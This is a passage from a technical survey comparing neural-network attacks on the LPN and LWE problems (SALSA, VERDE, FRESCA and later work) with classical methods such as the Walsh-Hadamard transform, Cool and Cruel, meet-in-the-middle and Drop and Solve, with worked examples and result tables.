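The 26-bit problem comes from an attack on a larger one. Esser and colleagues solved LPN with n = 135 and a noise rate of 0.25 in 5.69 days, using a hybrid of several methods:

1. They collected samples in which ten chosen bits of a were zero, leaving 125 bits.
2. Three rounds of BKW removed another 99 bits, which left 26 bits and raised the noise rate to 0.498.
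3. Elimination solved the 26-bit problem in 3.12 days.
4. With those 26 bits known, they recovered the other 109 in less than seven hours.

Jiang and colleagues replaced the third step with their network. They report solving n = 125 in 3.5 hours, compared with 4.22 days for the classical hybrid. BKW still did most of the shortening, and the network solved only the reduced problem that remained.

The 4.22 days are the 5.69 days of the 135-bit run minus the 1.47 days spent collecting the first set of samples, not the time of a separate run on a 125-bit problem. Esser and colleagues later spent another 0.74 days collecting a second set in the same way, because the first had not left enough samples after BKW. An attacker who starts with 125 bits can skip nearly all of that work too, so a fairer figure for the classical hybrid is about 3.5 days. The network version is still about 24 times faster,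 and nearly all of the time it saves is time the classical hybrid spent on elimination.

### The missing baseline

At a noise rate of 0.498, elimination is hardly better than trying every secret. For n = 26, it needs about 61 million attempts on average, and there are 67 million possible secrets. Jiang and colleagues did not compare their network with the Walsh-Hadamard transform or with MMT. Omitting the transform matters more, because MMT benefits from errors being less common than correct labels, and at this noise rate they are almost equally common.

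The transform gives each candidate secret a score, which is the number of samples it agrees with minus the number it disagrees with. Suppose the secret has two bits and the attacker has three samples for each of the four possible inputs. For each input, the attacker first subtracts the number of 1 labels from the number of 0 labels:

| Input a | 00 | 01 | 10 | 11 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labels of 0 minus labels of 1 | 3 | 1 | −3 | −1 |

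The transform then takes the sum and difference of each pair. The first pair gives 3 + 1 = 4 and 3 − 1 = 2, and the second gives −4 and −2. Combining these results in the same way gives 4 − 4 = 0, 2 − 2 = 0, 4 + 4 = 8 and 2 + 2 = 4, which are the scores of the secrets 00, 01, 10 and 11. The secret 10 has the highest score because it agrees with ten of the twelve samples.

This took eight additions and subtractions. In general the transform needs n · 2^n of them, because it makes n passes over a table with 2^n entries. For the 26-bit problem that is

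26 × 2^26 ≈ 1.7 billion

A single processor core that performs a billion additions per second would finish in about two seconds. With four-byte entries, the table takes up about 270 megabytes. Scoring the 67 million secrets one at a time on the same data would take about 3 × 10^14 comparisons.

The number of samples is modest as well. Wiggers and Samardjiska (2021), in *Practically Solving LPN*, estimate that the transform needs about

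4n · ln 2 / (1 − 2τ)²

For n = 26 and τ = 0.498, this comes to 4.5 million samples, roughly as many as Esser and colleagues had and about 4% of the number the network used. With that many samples, the correct secret's expected score is 8.5 standard deviations above zero, while the highest score among the wrong secrets is typically about 5.6 standard deviations above zero. The transform would therefore almost always find the correct secret.

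These figures for the transform are calculated from textbook formulas, not measured. Reading and sorting the samples would add time, and memory access would slow the later passes. But the network took 66 minutes on eight GPUs, so the transform would still be faster on one core even if it took a hundred times longer than calculated. At n = 20, the transform needs about 21 million additions, while the network took 730 seconds.

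The claim that networks outperform classical algorithms at high noise and low dimension is therefore true of elimination but almost certainly not of the transform. These conditions suit the transform best, because a short secret keeps its table small and high noise only increases the number of samples to read.

This was known before the 2023 study. Éric Levieil and Pierre-Alain Fouque used the transform on LPN in 2006, and Wiggers and Samardjiska compared it directly with elimination in 2021. Each additional bit doubles the transform's work at any noise rate but multiplies the number of elimination attempts by 1/(1 − τ), which is 1.33 when the noise rate τ is 0.25 and 1.99 when it is 0.498. Because every BKW round raises the noise rate, Wiggers and Samardjiska concluded that the transform is the better final step after several rounds. They presented this as a correction to Esser and colleagues,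 who had recommended elimination for that step.

The transform is limited by memory. At n = 40 its table would take up more than four terabytes, while a two-layer network would still fit easily on one GPU. If networks could learn parities of that length from very noisy labels, they would be useful where the transform needs too much memory. The 26-bit result is far from that length, and the network itself learned only 20 bits. The bound on gradients for parities suggests that training becomes much harder with each added bit.

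The experiments still establish something about networks. Gradient descent found a 20-bit parity from labels that were right only 50.2 percent of the time.

### Larger problems

The table lists the largest problems in these papers, along with the hybrid that uses a network. Esser and colleagues used 64 threads. Wiggers and Samardjiska used 80 and limited memory to 64 gigabytes. Their method is a version of Coded-BKW, which also uses error-correcting codes to shorten the samples.

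| n | Noise rate | Method | Time | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 243 | 0.125 | filtering and MMT | 15.1 days | Esser and colleagues |
| 200 | 0.125 | Coded-BKW | 4.8 hours | Wiggers and Samardjiska |
| 125 | 0.25 | BKW and a network | 3.5 hours | Jiang and colleagues |
| 135 | 0.25 | filtering and MMT | 13.8 days | Esser and colleagues |
| 135 | 0.25 | BKW and elimination | 5.7 days | Esser and colleagues |
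| 150 | 0.25 | Coded-BKW | 4.7 hours | Wiggers and Samardjiska |
| 154 | 0.25 | Coded-BKW | 2.6 days | Wiggers and Samardjiska |

At a noise rate of 0.25, the classical attack from 2021 solved a problem 25 bits larger than the one the network hybrid solved, in only slightly more time and without GPUs. Wiggers and Samardjiska estimate that their attack needs about 2^44.5 operations for 150 bits and 2^38 for 128 bits. If running time scales with the number of operations, as it roughly did in their experiments, their program would solve a 128-bit problem in a few minutes. The estimates cover only the first part of the secret, but most of the work is in recovering that part.

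Even if a neural network had made the final step faster, it would not have helped them much. Their program spent most of its time discarding samples that did not have zeros in the required places, because memory was limited. For n = 154, it kept only about one sample in 65,000.

All these problems are much smaller than the ones cryptographers use. Esser and colleagues describe n = 512 with a noise rate of 0.125 as a common choice. Wiggers and Samardjiska estimate that attacking it would take 2^114 operations with 128 gibibytes of memory, or about 2^77 minutes on their machine. With 2^80 bits of memory, far more than any computer has, the estimate falls to 2^78 operations.

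### Work since 2023

Nobody appears to have published a replication of the 2023 experiments, a comparison of the networks with the Walsh-Hadamard transform, or a larger LPN record set with a network. Jiang and colleagues remark that neural cryptanalysis has succeeded mostly against block ciphers.

Other recent research on LPN includes *Quantum approaches to learning parity with noise* (2026), which studies quantum algorithms for the problem, and *Towards Worst-case Hardness for Low-Noise LPN* (Aggarwal, Gupta and colleagues, 2026), which addresses a gap in the theory. Researchers have proved that solving random instances of LWE would also solve the hardest instances of certain other problems. Whether something comparable holds for LPN is still a central open question, and existing proofs cover only a limited range of noise rates. Confidence in LPN therefore depends more on the failure of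 known attacks, so it is important to test new attacks against the best existing ones.

The closest recent work on networks, *TESLA* (Ko, Kim and colleagues, 2026), changes their design by replacing the usual nonlinear function in each hidden unit with an adjustable mixture of sine and cosine waves. This suits parities, which alternate between 0 and 1 as the count t increases. A single wave can reproduce this pattern, while ordinary units have to build it one bend at a time.

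Ko and colleagues trained small networks on 100,000 samples. On parities of 32 bits without noise, their network was right 95.9 percent of the time, while SIREN, an earlier design that also uses sine waves, did no better than guessing. When 30 percent of the labels were wrong, which limits even a perfect network to 70 percent, their network scored 68.8 percent. Its advantage was less clear on shorter parities. At 24 bits with 20 percent of the labels wrong, SIREN scored 80.1 percent and their network scored 78.5 percent.

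Ko and colleagues also tested their network on LPN at a noise rate of 0.1, where its accuracy stayed high up to 27 bits and then declined. They compared it only with other network designs. It would have little value as an attack at this size, because 27 samples are all correct about 6 percent of the time, so Gaussian elimination finds the secret after about 17 attempts on average.

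## Experiments on learning with errors

Networks have recovered much larger secrets on LWE than on LPN, mainly because an attacker can use lattice reduction to make the data easier to learn from before training. Nearly all of this work comes from one group, most of them at Meta, who have published a series of attacks since 2022. The first was *SALSA* (Wenger, Chen and colleagues, 2022). *NoMod* (2025), a paper on a later attack, calls SALSA the first end-to-end machine learning attack on LWE with small, sparse secrets. PICANTE, VERDE and FRESCA are later versions of SALSA.

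### Reading a secret from a partly trained network

All versions train a transformer, the type of network behind modern language models, to predict b from the vector a. The transformer takes in the n entries of a as a sequence and learns how much weight to give each one when predicting b.

The attacker recovers s by comparing the trained network's predictions, since nobody can simply read s from the weights. Adding a number K to entry i of the vector a changes the true answer by K · sᵢ, so the answer stays the same if sᵢ is 0 and moves by K if sᵢ is 1. The attacker makes this change to many vectors, ranks the n positions by how far the network's prediction moves, and guesses that the top h positions are the non-zero entries of s. The original attack mostly used vectors that were zero except for one large entry, while later versions mostly change one entry of an ordinary vector by a large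 amount.

A guess at the secret s is easy to check on real samples, because b − ⟨a, s⟩ leaves only the small errors if the guess is right and values spread over the whole range from 0 to q − 1 if it is wrong. For q = 251, the standard deviation is 3 for a right guess and about 72 for a wrong one. Since a wrong guess only wastes time, the network does not have to be accurate. In the experiments by Wenger and colleagues, the loss stayed flat for a while and then began to fall, and the attack usually recovered the secret soon afterward, long before the network's predictions were reliable.

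SALSA was only a proof of concept. It recovered binary secrets with three ones at lengths up to 128, and with four ones at lengths below 70. Only 341,376 binary secrets of length 128 have three ones, so an ordinary computer could try them all almost immediately, whereas SALSA took 46 hours on two GPUs. It also needed between 2 million and 53 million samples, depending on the problem, while a Kyber key gives an attacker at most 1,280.

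### Why wrapping around is hard

Without the modulus, finding s would be linear regression, the routine task of fitting a weighted sum to data, and small errors would hardly matter. The modulus breaks the smooth relation between a and b. With q = 13, for example, sums of 12 and 13 differ by only 1, but their remainders are 12 and 0.

Wenger and colleagues tested how well transformers learn modular arithmetic with a fixed secret when there is no noise. When the secret had one entry, the network learned to multiply by it for moduli of up to 22 bits, but needed 10 to 50 examples for every possible input. With unrestricted secrets of two entries, it exceeded 90 percent accuracy only for moduli below about 1,000, and with more than two entries every network failed. Networks did better on binary secrets, handling those with up to eight entries.

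The researchers suspected that secrets with more ones were harder to recover because the sum wraps around the modulus more often. They tested this by restricting the entries of a to part of the range. At n = 50, networks had recovered secrets with at most four ones from full-range data, but with restricted entries they recovered secrets with up to 15. This explained the difficulty, but a real attacker cannot choose a and so cannot use the restriction.

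Li, Wenger and colleagues (2023) made the explanation more precise in *SALSA VERDE*. They wrote all numbers modulo q as values between −q/2 and q/2, and measured the share of samples in which ⟨a, s⟩ stays within that range without wrapping. In 210 experiments, the network recovered the secret when this share was above about 67 percent.

For entries spread evenly over the full range, the share depends only on the number of ones in the secret and can be calculated exactly. It is 75 percent for two ones, 66.7 percent for three, 59.9 percent for four and 55 percent for five. The observed threshold is therefore almost exactly at three ones, which is also where SALSA stopped at most lengths.

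Li and colleagues reach the same limit from the spread of the sum. A full-range entry has a standard deviation of q/√12, so the sum of h such entries has a standard deviation of √h · q/√12. About 68 percent of the sums stay within the range if this is no more than q/2, which gives

√h · q/√12 ≤ q/2, and therefore h ≤ 3

If the entries have only a fraction ρ of their original standard deviation, the limit becomes h ≤ 3/ρ².

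This is a rule of thumb and does not mean the network is just doing regression. With full-range entries, the answer is spread evenly over all q values unless every non-zero position of the secret is taken into account. As with parities in LPN, a network that has found two of the secret's three ones predicts no better than one that has found none. Regression would find nothing, because it estimates the effect of each entry separately.

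### Lattice reduction before training

An attacker cannot request samples with small entries but can make them from other samples. Adding and subtracting samples produces new samples with the same secret, and lattice reduction finds combinations in which the entries of a are small. The errors also add up, so the attacker has to balance smaller entries against larger errors.

Li, Malhou and colleagues (2023) built their *SALSA PICANTE* attack on this step, which also removed the need for millions of samples. PICANTE starts with 4n samples, picks n of them at random, and reduces them to get up to 2n new ones. Repeating this with thousands of different selections yields about four million training examples. Networks trained on these examples did about as well as those trained on examples made from 2.2 million independent samples.

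At n = 350, PICANTE recovered one of five secrets with 60 ones. There are about 2^227 such secrets, far too many to search. Reducing the data took 6,000 runs of 194 hours each, or about 1.2 million CPU hours, while training took roughly three days on one GPU. The amount of reduction mattered more than the network. A somewhat stronger reduction setting, which took 194 hours per run instead of 152, raised the largest number of ones in a recovered secret from 25 to 60, and larger networks brought no improvement.

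VERDE made the reduction step much faster, cutting the time per run from 338 hours to 7.5 at n = 256 with a 20-bit modulus. It also recovered secrets with entries of −1, 0 and 1, for which the attacker must find the signs of the non-zero entries as well as their positions. If two entries of the secret are equal, adding a number to one of the corresponding entries of a and subtracting it from the other leaves b unchanged. VERDE compares the model's predictions before and after such changes to sort the non-zero entries into two groups, leaving only two secrets to check.

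The highest weight was 63, at n = 512 with a 41-bit modulus. Li and colleagues tested secrets after different amounts of reduction. The table compares their results with the formula's limit.

| Days of lattice reduction | Remaining spread ρ | Limit from 3/ρ² | Highest weight recovered (binary) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 0.519 | 11 | 20 |
| 10 | 0.469 | 14 | 28 |
| 14 | 0.423 | 17 | 40 |
| 20 | 0.380 | 21 | 49 |
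| 28 | 0.343 | 25 | 55 |
| 35 | 0.323 | 29 | 63 |

The network was the same in every row. With enough processors to do all the lattice reduction in parallel, the record attack would take 858 hours, including 840 for the reduction.

A smaller modulus makes the attack harder because lattice reduction shrinks the entries less. At n = 256, cutting the modulus from 20 bits to 12 raised ρ from 0.43 to 0.77, and the highest weight VERDE recovered in its standard tests fell from 33 to 6.

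Stevens, Wenger and colleagues (2024), in *SALSA FRESCA*, used a newer reduction program that cut the time per run at n = 512 from about 350 hours to 13. They also changed how the network reads numbers. Earlier versions split each number into two digits and treated every digit as a separate symbol, so the network had to learn from scratch that 5 is close to 6. FRESCA places each number a on a circle, at the point

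(cos(2πa/q), sin(2πa/q))

On this circle 0 and q − 1 are neighbours, as they should be. The new format also halves the length of the input.

FRESCA was the first of these attacks to reach n = 1024, the smallest length in the homomorphic encryption standard. The secret had a weight of only 13, and the modulus was 50 bits long, which is larger than the moduli proposed for that length and makes the problem easier. Throughout the series, each record in length came with a larger modulus.

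| Attack | n | Modulus | Highest weight at that length | Samples collected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SALSA | 128 | 8 bits | 3 | about 5 million |
| PICANTE | 350 | 32 bits | 60 | 1,400 |
| VERDE | 512 | 41 bits | 63 | 2,048 |
| FRESCA | 1024 | 50 bits | 13 | 4,096 |

Stevens and colleagues also tried training a network on 150 known secrets before giving it a new one. This cut the average number of reduced examples it needed from 1.7 million to 409,000, but slowed recovery. As with PICANTE, network size made little difference. A network with 1.3 million weights recovered 23 of 100 secrets, and one with 27 million recovered 24. The researchers concluded that their models "are not yet learning modular arithmetic", because success still depended on how rarely the sums wrapped around.

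### Cruel and cool entries

VERDE's results were about twice as good as the formula predicts. An observation in *The Cool and the Cruel* (Nolte, Malhou and colleagues, 2024) helps to explain this. Lattice reduction leaves the first columns of the data spread over the full range and shrinks the rest, usually to less than 30 percent of their original standard deviation. Nolte and colleagues call the secret entries that correspond to the unreduced columns "cruel" and the others "cool".

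The number of cruel entries is roughly ρ²n, so it depends heavily on the modulus. In the reported data for n = 512, a 41-bit modulus gave 75 cruel entries and a 28-bit modulus gave 228.

A non-zero cruel entry adds as much variance to the sum as an entry of unreduced data, while a non-zero cool entry adds less than a tenth as much. The sum can include about three full-range entries before it wraps too often, so earlier networks recovered only secrets with at most three non-zero cruel entries, however many non-zero cool entries there were. The formula assumes that the non-zero entries are spread evenly over the columns, but the secrets that VERDE recovered had unusually few in the cruel part.

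Recovering a high-weight secret therefore depends partly on luck. With 46 cruel columns out of 512, a random secret of weight 63 has on average between five and six of its ones in the cruel columns. A later estimate is that VERDE can recover 15 percent of such secrets. An attacker who fails can shuffle the columns and try again, which may put fewer ones in the cruel columns but requires repeating the lattice reduction. Li and colleagues found that some secrets became recoverable this way.

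The division also splits the attack into two tasks. If even one non-zero cruel entry is missing, the answer looks random, so the attacker has to find all of them together. The attacker can then subtract their contribution from b. What remains wraps around less often, and ordinary regression can usually find the cool entries.

### Teaching networks to add

If wrapping is the obstacle, one remedy is to make networks better at modular arithmetic. *Making Hard Problems Easier with Custom Data Distributions and Loss Regularization* (2024) studies this on a task with no secret or noise, in which the network adds N numbers modulo q. For 16 numbers and q = 257, a standard transformer's error was within 0.5 percent of q on 1.3 percent of the tests, about as often as guessing would achieve. The paper's methods raised this to 99.8 percent and also worked for up to 128 numbers.

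One of the changes was to include training examples with many zeros, whose sums wrap less often. The other was to correct a flaw in the loss. Suppose the network's output is a point at distance r from the centre of the circle, while the right answer lies on the circle at distance 1. If the angle θ between them is random, the average squared distance is

average of (1 + r² − 2r cos θ) = 1 + r²

An untrained network can therefore reduce its loss by moving every output towards the centre. At the centre, the loss is 1 whatever the right answer is, and the network stops learning. Adding a penalty of 0.1 · (r² + 1/r²) prevents this, because 1/r² becomes very large near the centre.

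The result shows that transformers can represent long modular sums, but it does not apply directly to LWE. In LWE, the network must also learn which entries contribute to the sum, and an attacker cannot request labelled samples that are mostly zeros. The corrected loss is easier to reuse, and later attacks on LWE have adopted it.

### Larger and repeated training sets

Until 2025, researchers in this field trained on about four million reduced examples per setting, because lattice reduction took so much computation. That year, Saxena and colleagues published TAPAS, a collection of five much larger, freely downloadable data sets. The last column of the table gives the highest weight of any secret that a network recovered in their baseline tests. The tests used only secrets with three or four cruel ones, so they do not measure how often the attack would succeed on random secrets.

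| n | Modulus | Reduced examples | CPU hours | Cruel columns | Highest weight (binary) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 256 | 20 bits | 400 million | 40.5 million | 37 | 33 |
| 512 | 12 bits | 40 million | 0.35 million | 411 | 6 |
| 512 | 28 bits | 40 million | 0.66 million | 225 | 9 |
| 512 | 41 bits | 40 million | 0.65 million | 69 | 63 |
| 1024 | 26 bits | 40 million | 0.32 million | 750 | 5 |

Saxena and colleagues also published the matrices that carry out the reduction. Reduction depends only on the vectors a, so researchers can reuse the data for any secret by calculating new answers. A real attacker would have to reduce the samples from each target separately.

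In April 2026, Alfarano, Saxena and colleagues reported in *Improving ML Attacks on LWE with Data Repetition and Stepwise Regression* that larger training sets let networks recover secrets with more than three 1s among the cruel bits. Showing the network the same examples many times also helped. Charton and Kempe had already found that a transformer could learn multiplication modulo 67 from a small set of repeated examples, but not from a large set used once.

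The cleanest test used data without lattice reduction, at n = 64 with a 20-bit modulus. One million examples, each used once, were enough to recover secrets with three ones. For secrets with six ones and noisy answers, the network needed 50 million examples, each used 20 times. Counting repeats, it trained on a billion examples to find one of 75 million possible secrets. Six ones is still twice the limit that the earlier rule implied.

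On reduced data, Alfarano and colleagues also told the network which columns were cruel, used the corrected loss, and after each round of training used the network's ranking of the columns to test 15,000 guesses at the cruel entries. They replaced the regression that finds the cool entries. The old method estimated all of them at once, while the new one repeatedly removes the entry that looks most like a zero and reruns the regression on the rest, until only the ones are left. A refined version also removes likely ones when they outnumber the remaining zeros. In a test at n = 256 on secrets with 52 ones among the cool entries, where the cruel entries were known, the old method recovered none of 20 secrets and the refined version recovered 14.

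Some of the researchers' training data was synthetic. They measured how far lattice reduction shrinks each part of the data and how much error it adds, then generated random examples with the same properties. Generating hundreds of millions of examples took about 1,000 CPU hours. This method works only in experiments, because calculating the answers requires the secret. Where the researchers had similar amounts of synthetic and real reduced data, the results were close.

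| n | Modulus | Earlier networks | Alfarano and colleagues, reduced data | Alfarano and colleagues, synthetic data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 256 | 12 bits | 8 | 14 | 14 |
| 256 | 20 bits | 33 | 70 | 70 |
| 512 | 28 bits | 9 | 12 | 12 |
| 512 | 41 bits | 66 | 70 | 75 |

The figures are the highest weights recovered for binary secrets. The secret of weight 70 at n = 256 had eight cruel 1s. The paper's headline result for n = 512 is a weight of 75 with seven cruel 1s, but the network reached it only on synthetic data. On data from actual lattice reduction, it reached 70. For secrets that also contain −1, it reached 75 on synthetic data and 65 on reduced data, while FRESCA had already reached 66.

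The success rate improved much more than the highest weight did. Alfarano and colleagues estimate that their attack recovers 91 percent of secrets of weight 63 at n = 512, compared with 15 percent for VERDE. For weight 33 at n = 256, the figures are 98 and 33 percent.

Larger training sets account for only part of the gain. At n = 256 with a 20-bit modulus, the new attack recovered a secret of weight 55 from four million examples used once, about the amount of data VERDE had used to reach 33. The improvement from 33 to 55 must have come from the other changes, or from trying more networks, since the results are the best of 80. Repeating the same four million examples 50 times raised the weight to 65. Reaching 70 took 100 million examples, which required 25 times as much lattice reduction.

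### A scaling relation for one secret

Alfarano and colleagues also measured how the number of guesses needed to find the cruel entries, A, depends on the total number of training examples, D, counting repeats. For each number of repetitions they fitted

ln A = C − α · ln D

The exponent α was 0.70 when the network saw each example once, 1.31 with two repetitions, 1.45 with five and 1.95 with 50. Doubling D therefore divides the number of guesses by about 1.6 without repetition and by about 3.9 with 50 repetitions.

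C rises with the exponent, so a larger exponent does not always mean fewer guesses. At D = 400 million, the fitted values give about 460,000 guesses for examples used once, 12,000 for examples used five times and 320,000 for examples used 50 times. A moderate number of repetitions is best at that size, and it requires only 80 million different examples instead of 400 million.

The relation describes a single secret of weight 70 at n = 256, using the best of eight networks each time, so it is a weak basis for predicting results on larger problems. In a separate test on three secrets, networks with up to 12 layers needed no fewer guesses than networks with four. Extra training compute therefore seems more useful for further passes over the same examples than for larger networks.

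### The network's share of the work

Lattice reduction takes most of the computation. Alfarano and colleagues used about 42 million CPU hours for it, including 40.4 million for the data set with n = 256 and a 20-bit modulus. Training one network took about five days on one GPU. Lattice reduction also determines how many entries are cruel, and regression finds the cool ones. The network only ranks the cruel columns, which reduces the number of guesses.

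How much this shortens the search depends on the setting. At n = 256 with a 20-bit modulus, there are 34 cruel columns and about 18 million ways to place eight ones among them. For the secret in the scaling experiment, the best training reduced the search to roughly 12,000 guesses at D = 400 million, about 1,500 times fewer. However, an attack that makes 15,000 guesses after every 2.5 million examples can make up to 12 million over a full training run of two billion. Many of these guesses are probably repeats, but the total is not far below the 18 million needed to try every possibility.

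The ranking helps more when more columns are cruel. At n = 512 with a 28-bit modulus, five ones can be placed among 224 columns in about 4.5 billion ways, so 12 million guesses cover less than 0.3 percent of them. The network probably could not have recovered such secrets without learning something about where the ones are.

Even there, its highest weight of 12 only equals that of the Cool and Cruel attack. Nolte and colleagues built that attack on their observation, and it searches for the cruel entries by brute force, without a network. On reduced data for n = 512 with a 41-bit modulus, it found a secret of weight 60 in about six minutes on one GPU.

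## Comparisons with classical attacks on learning with errors

The SALSA papers mostly measure progress against earlier versions of SALSA. Recovering secrets with a higher Hamming weight shows that a new version improves on the old one, but not whether a classical attack could have recovered the same secrets faster. Determining that requires running both attacks on the same problem and counting the resources each uses. Researchers have published several comparisons since 2023, and the results depend heavily on which classical attack they ran.

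### Four attacks on realistic parameters

Members of the SALSA team made the largest comparison themselves, in *Benchmarking Attacks on Learning with Errors* (Wenger, Saxena and colleagues, 2024). They argued that confidence in LWE schemes rests too much on theory. Designers choose parameters using the Lattice Estimator, a program that predicts how much computation known attacks need, but few people had run those attacks on realistic problems. The researchers kept the length and modulus at or near the values used in real schemes and made the secrets artificially sparse. They scored each attack by the highest Hamming weight at which it recovered a secret.

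They ran four attacks:

- The standard lattice attack, also called the primal attack, builds a lattice whose shortest vector contains the secret and uses lattice reduction to look for it.
- SALSA trains a transformer on reduced data.
- Cool and Cruel uses the same kind of reduced data but searches for the cruel entries by brute force, without a network.
- A meet-in-the-middle attack stores partial guesses in a table and looks for pairs that fit together. This version solves only the decision problem, so it detects that a secret exists without finding it.

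The standard attack recovered nothing in any setting. The table gives the highest weights for the other three.

| Modelled on | Length of secret | Modulus | SALSA | Cool and Cruel | Meet in the middle (decision only) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kyber | 512 | 12 bits | 9 | 11 | 4 |
| Kyber | 512 | 28 bits | 18 | 25 | 12 |
| Kyber | 768 | 35 bits | 16 | 19 | 14 |
| Homomorphic encryption | 1,024 | 26 bits | 10 | 11 | 9 |
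| Homomorphic encryption | 1,024 | 29 bits | 10 | 12 | 9 |
| Homomorphic encryption | 1,024 | 50 bits | 17 | 20 | 16 |

Only the first row uses Kyber's modulus, 3,329. In that setting, SALSA took 36 hours and Cool and Cruel took 28.1, while the standard attack had found nothing after more than 1,100 hours. These times are the best results, and most attempts failed. SALSA recovered one of ten secrets at weight 9 and none at weight 8, while Cool and Cruel recovered six of ten at weight 9 and two of ten at weight 11.

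The times in hours also leave out large differences in hardware. SALSA's 36 hours consisted of 28 hours on 3,216 processors and 8 hours on 256 GPUs. It needed 256 GPUs because it trained a separate network on each of 256 rotated versions of the reduced data. Kyber's structured variant of LWE makes these rotations possible, and one of them may line up the cruel columns with a part of the secret that has unusually few nonzero entries. Cool and Cruel needed only 161 processors for its lattice reduction because it works with 100,000 reduced examples instead of two million.

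The standard attack ran on one processor because Wenger and colleagues could not split it across machines. It therefore ran for about 1,100 processor hours, compared with SALSA's 90,000. The Lattice Estimator had predicted that the attack would take about 10^61 years to recover a secret of weight 4. The researchers tried it anyway, with much less lattice reduction than the estimated requirement.

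The benchmark is therefore good evidence that Cool and Cruel beats SALSA, which it did in all six settings, but it provides little evidence about the best classical attacks. Wenger and colleagues chose attacks with public code and left hybrids of guessing and the standard attack to future work. They had reason to use the standard attack as their baseline, since the practical records on LWE so far come from it, as Karenin, Kirshanova and colleagues note in *Fast Slicer for Batch-CVP* (2025). However, guessing becomes much more useful when secrets are very sparse.

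The experiments did support measuring attacks as well as estimating them. One pass of BKZ with block size 50 took 21.8 hours, while one cost model predicted about nine minutes and another about nine hours. These models count abstract operations, which the researchers converted to time by treating each operation as one processor cycle, so the conversion may explain part of the discrepancy.

Poor random numbers can make an attack look much stronger than it is. When the vectors a came from a weak generator in the C programming language, SALSA recovered secrets of weight 90 at n = 256 with a 12-bit modulus in all five attempts. With better random numbers, the highest weight it has recovered at that length and modulus is 14.

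### Two simple attacks on VERDE's problems

Specialists in lattice attacks had objected to the choice of baseline before the benchmark appeared. Ducas, Postlethwaite and Sotáková (2023) made this objection in *Salsa Verde versus the Actual State of the Art*, slides for a session of short talks at the CRYPTO conference in August 2023. Sotáková had co-written PICANTE.

The three researchers attacked two problems that VERDE had solved, using a single processor core. On one, a meet-in-the-middle attack written in Python took 0.2 hours, 270 times less processor time than VERDE had used. On the other, the standard lattice attack, rescaled to account for the small secret, took 12 to 24 hours, 990 times less than VERDE. The scripts totaled fewer than 100 lines.

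A meet-in-the-middle attack works well here because a sparse secret splits into two even sparser halves. There are about 410 trillion binary secrets of length 256 with eight ones, but only 175 million with four. An attacker can store what each half with four ones contributes to the answers, then look for two halves that together explain the samples. The match is only approximate because of the errors in LWE, which complicates the search but does not prevent it. Memory is the main limit, because the table grows quickly with the number of nonzero entries in the secret.

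Ducas and colleagues concluded that VERDE was "several orders of magnitude behind the state of the art". They had measured this on two problems and marked the rest with question marks. The best classical attack on the unmeasured problems was a hybrid of lattice reduction and meet in the middle, which had been described in models and predictions but had no public implementation. Wenger and colleagues needed public code, so they would have had to write the attack themselves to include it.

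### Cool and Cruel as a dual attack

Karenin and colleagues gave a more detailed response in a paper first posted in May 2025 and later accepted at EUROCRYPT 2026. One of their results is that Cool and Cruel is a version of a dual attack that Martin Albrecht published in 2017.

A dual attack combines samples so that most of the secret has little effect on the answer. For a combined sample, with its columns divided into a cruel part and a cool part,

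b − ⟨a_cruel, s_cruel⟩ = ⟨a_cool, s_cool⟩ + e (mod q)

The right-hand side tends to be small because lattice reduction has shrunk a_cool and the secret is sparse. A correct guess of s_cruel therefore gives values clustered around zero, while a wrong guess gives values spread over the whole range.

If q = 101, a = (47, 3, −2), s = (1, 0, 1) and e = 1, and only the first column is cruel, then b = 47 − 2 + 1 = 46. Guessing that the first entry of s is 1 leaves 46 − 47 = −1, and guessing 0 leaves 46. A single sample could mislead, but the right guess becomes clear over thousands of them.

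Albrecht's attack also divides the columns into two groups, shrinks one, guesses the secret entries for the other and tests whether the remainders cluster. Karenin and colleagues wrote both attacks in the same notation and showed that the two run the final test on the same numbers, apart from scaling and some added zeros. One small difference is that Albrecht's attacker decides in advance how many entries to guess, while the Cool and Cruel attacker gets that number from the reduced data.

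They also explained the sharp boundary between cruel and cool columns. The starting basis contains vectors with a single non-zero entry, equal to q. With limited effort, BKZ leaves the first ones untouched and shortens the rest. Cryptographers have known this pattern as the Z-shape since at least 2007. Each untouched vector corresponds to one cruel column. In tests at n = 128 with four moduli, the boundary fell exactly where the untouched vectors ended, although the researchers who introduced Cool and Cruel had written that their observation was distinct from the Z-shape.

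The argument about SALSA is looser. SALSA trains on the same reduced data, and its test, which changes one entry of a, resembles a step in Oded Regev's method for turning a decision solver into a search solver. Regev's step changes one entry in a way that leaves the samples structured if a guess about the secret is right and makes them random if it is wrong. Karenin and colleagues infer that the network appears to act as a "black box dual attack", but they did not examine what it computes. Their explanation is plausible, but researchers have not tested it the way they tested the explanation of Gohr's network.

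Saxena and colleagues describe SALSA and Cool and Cruel as "the two existing AI attacks on LWE", but Cool and Cruel, the stronger of the two, contains no neural network and follows a design from 2017.

### Guessing where the zeros are

The other part of the response was to run a version of the standard attack suited to sparse secrets. In Drop and Solve, which dates from 2001, the attacker picks k positions at random, assumes that the secret is zero at all of them and deletes those columns. Lattice reduction then has a smaller problem to solve. If the assumption is wrong, the attacker picks again. For a secret of length n and weight h, the chance of a correct choice is

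C(n − h, k) / C(n, k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k positions out of n. At n = 128 with 20 non-zero entries, dropping 32 positions works about once in 554 attempts.

Sparse secrets also allow a shortcut when the modulus is large. Karenin and colleagues rounded the samples to a much smaller modulus, which lets lattice reduction run with less numerical precision. Rounding adds an error of up to one half for b and for each column where the secret is non-zero, so the new error has a variance of about (h + 1)/12, or a standard deviation of 1.3 for h = 20. With a dense secret, rounding errors from hundreds of columns would add up.

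They compared Drop and Solve with Cool and Cruel on one machine, giving Cool and Cruel slightly more time. Drop and Solve succeeded more often in six of eight configurations. Cool and Cruel succeeded more often in the other two, both with weight 8 at n = 192. In one of those, Cool and Cruel recovered all ten secrets and Drop and Solve recovered five. The paper's abstract says that the primal attack outperforms Cool and Cruel, but on this evidence the two were comparable.

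Guess and Verify gave a much clearer result. This variant, which Martin Albrecht, Benjamin Curtis and Thomas Wunderer analysed in 2019, allows a few non-zero entries among the dropped positions. Suppose the secret has 11 non-zero entries out of 1,024 and the attacker drops 768 positions. The chance that all 768 are zero is about one in five million, but the chance that exactly three are non-zero is about one in a thousand. There are some 600 million ways to place three entries of 1 or −1 among 768 positions. The attacker needs to reduce the basis only once and can then quickly check each placement against it.

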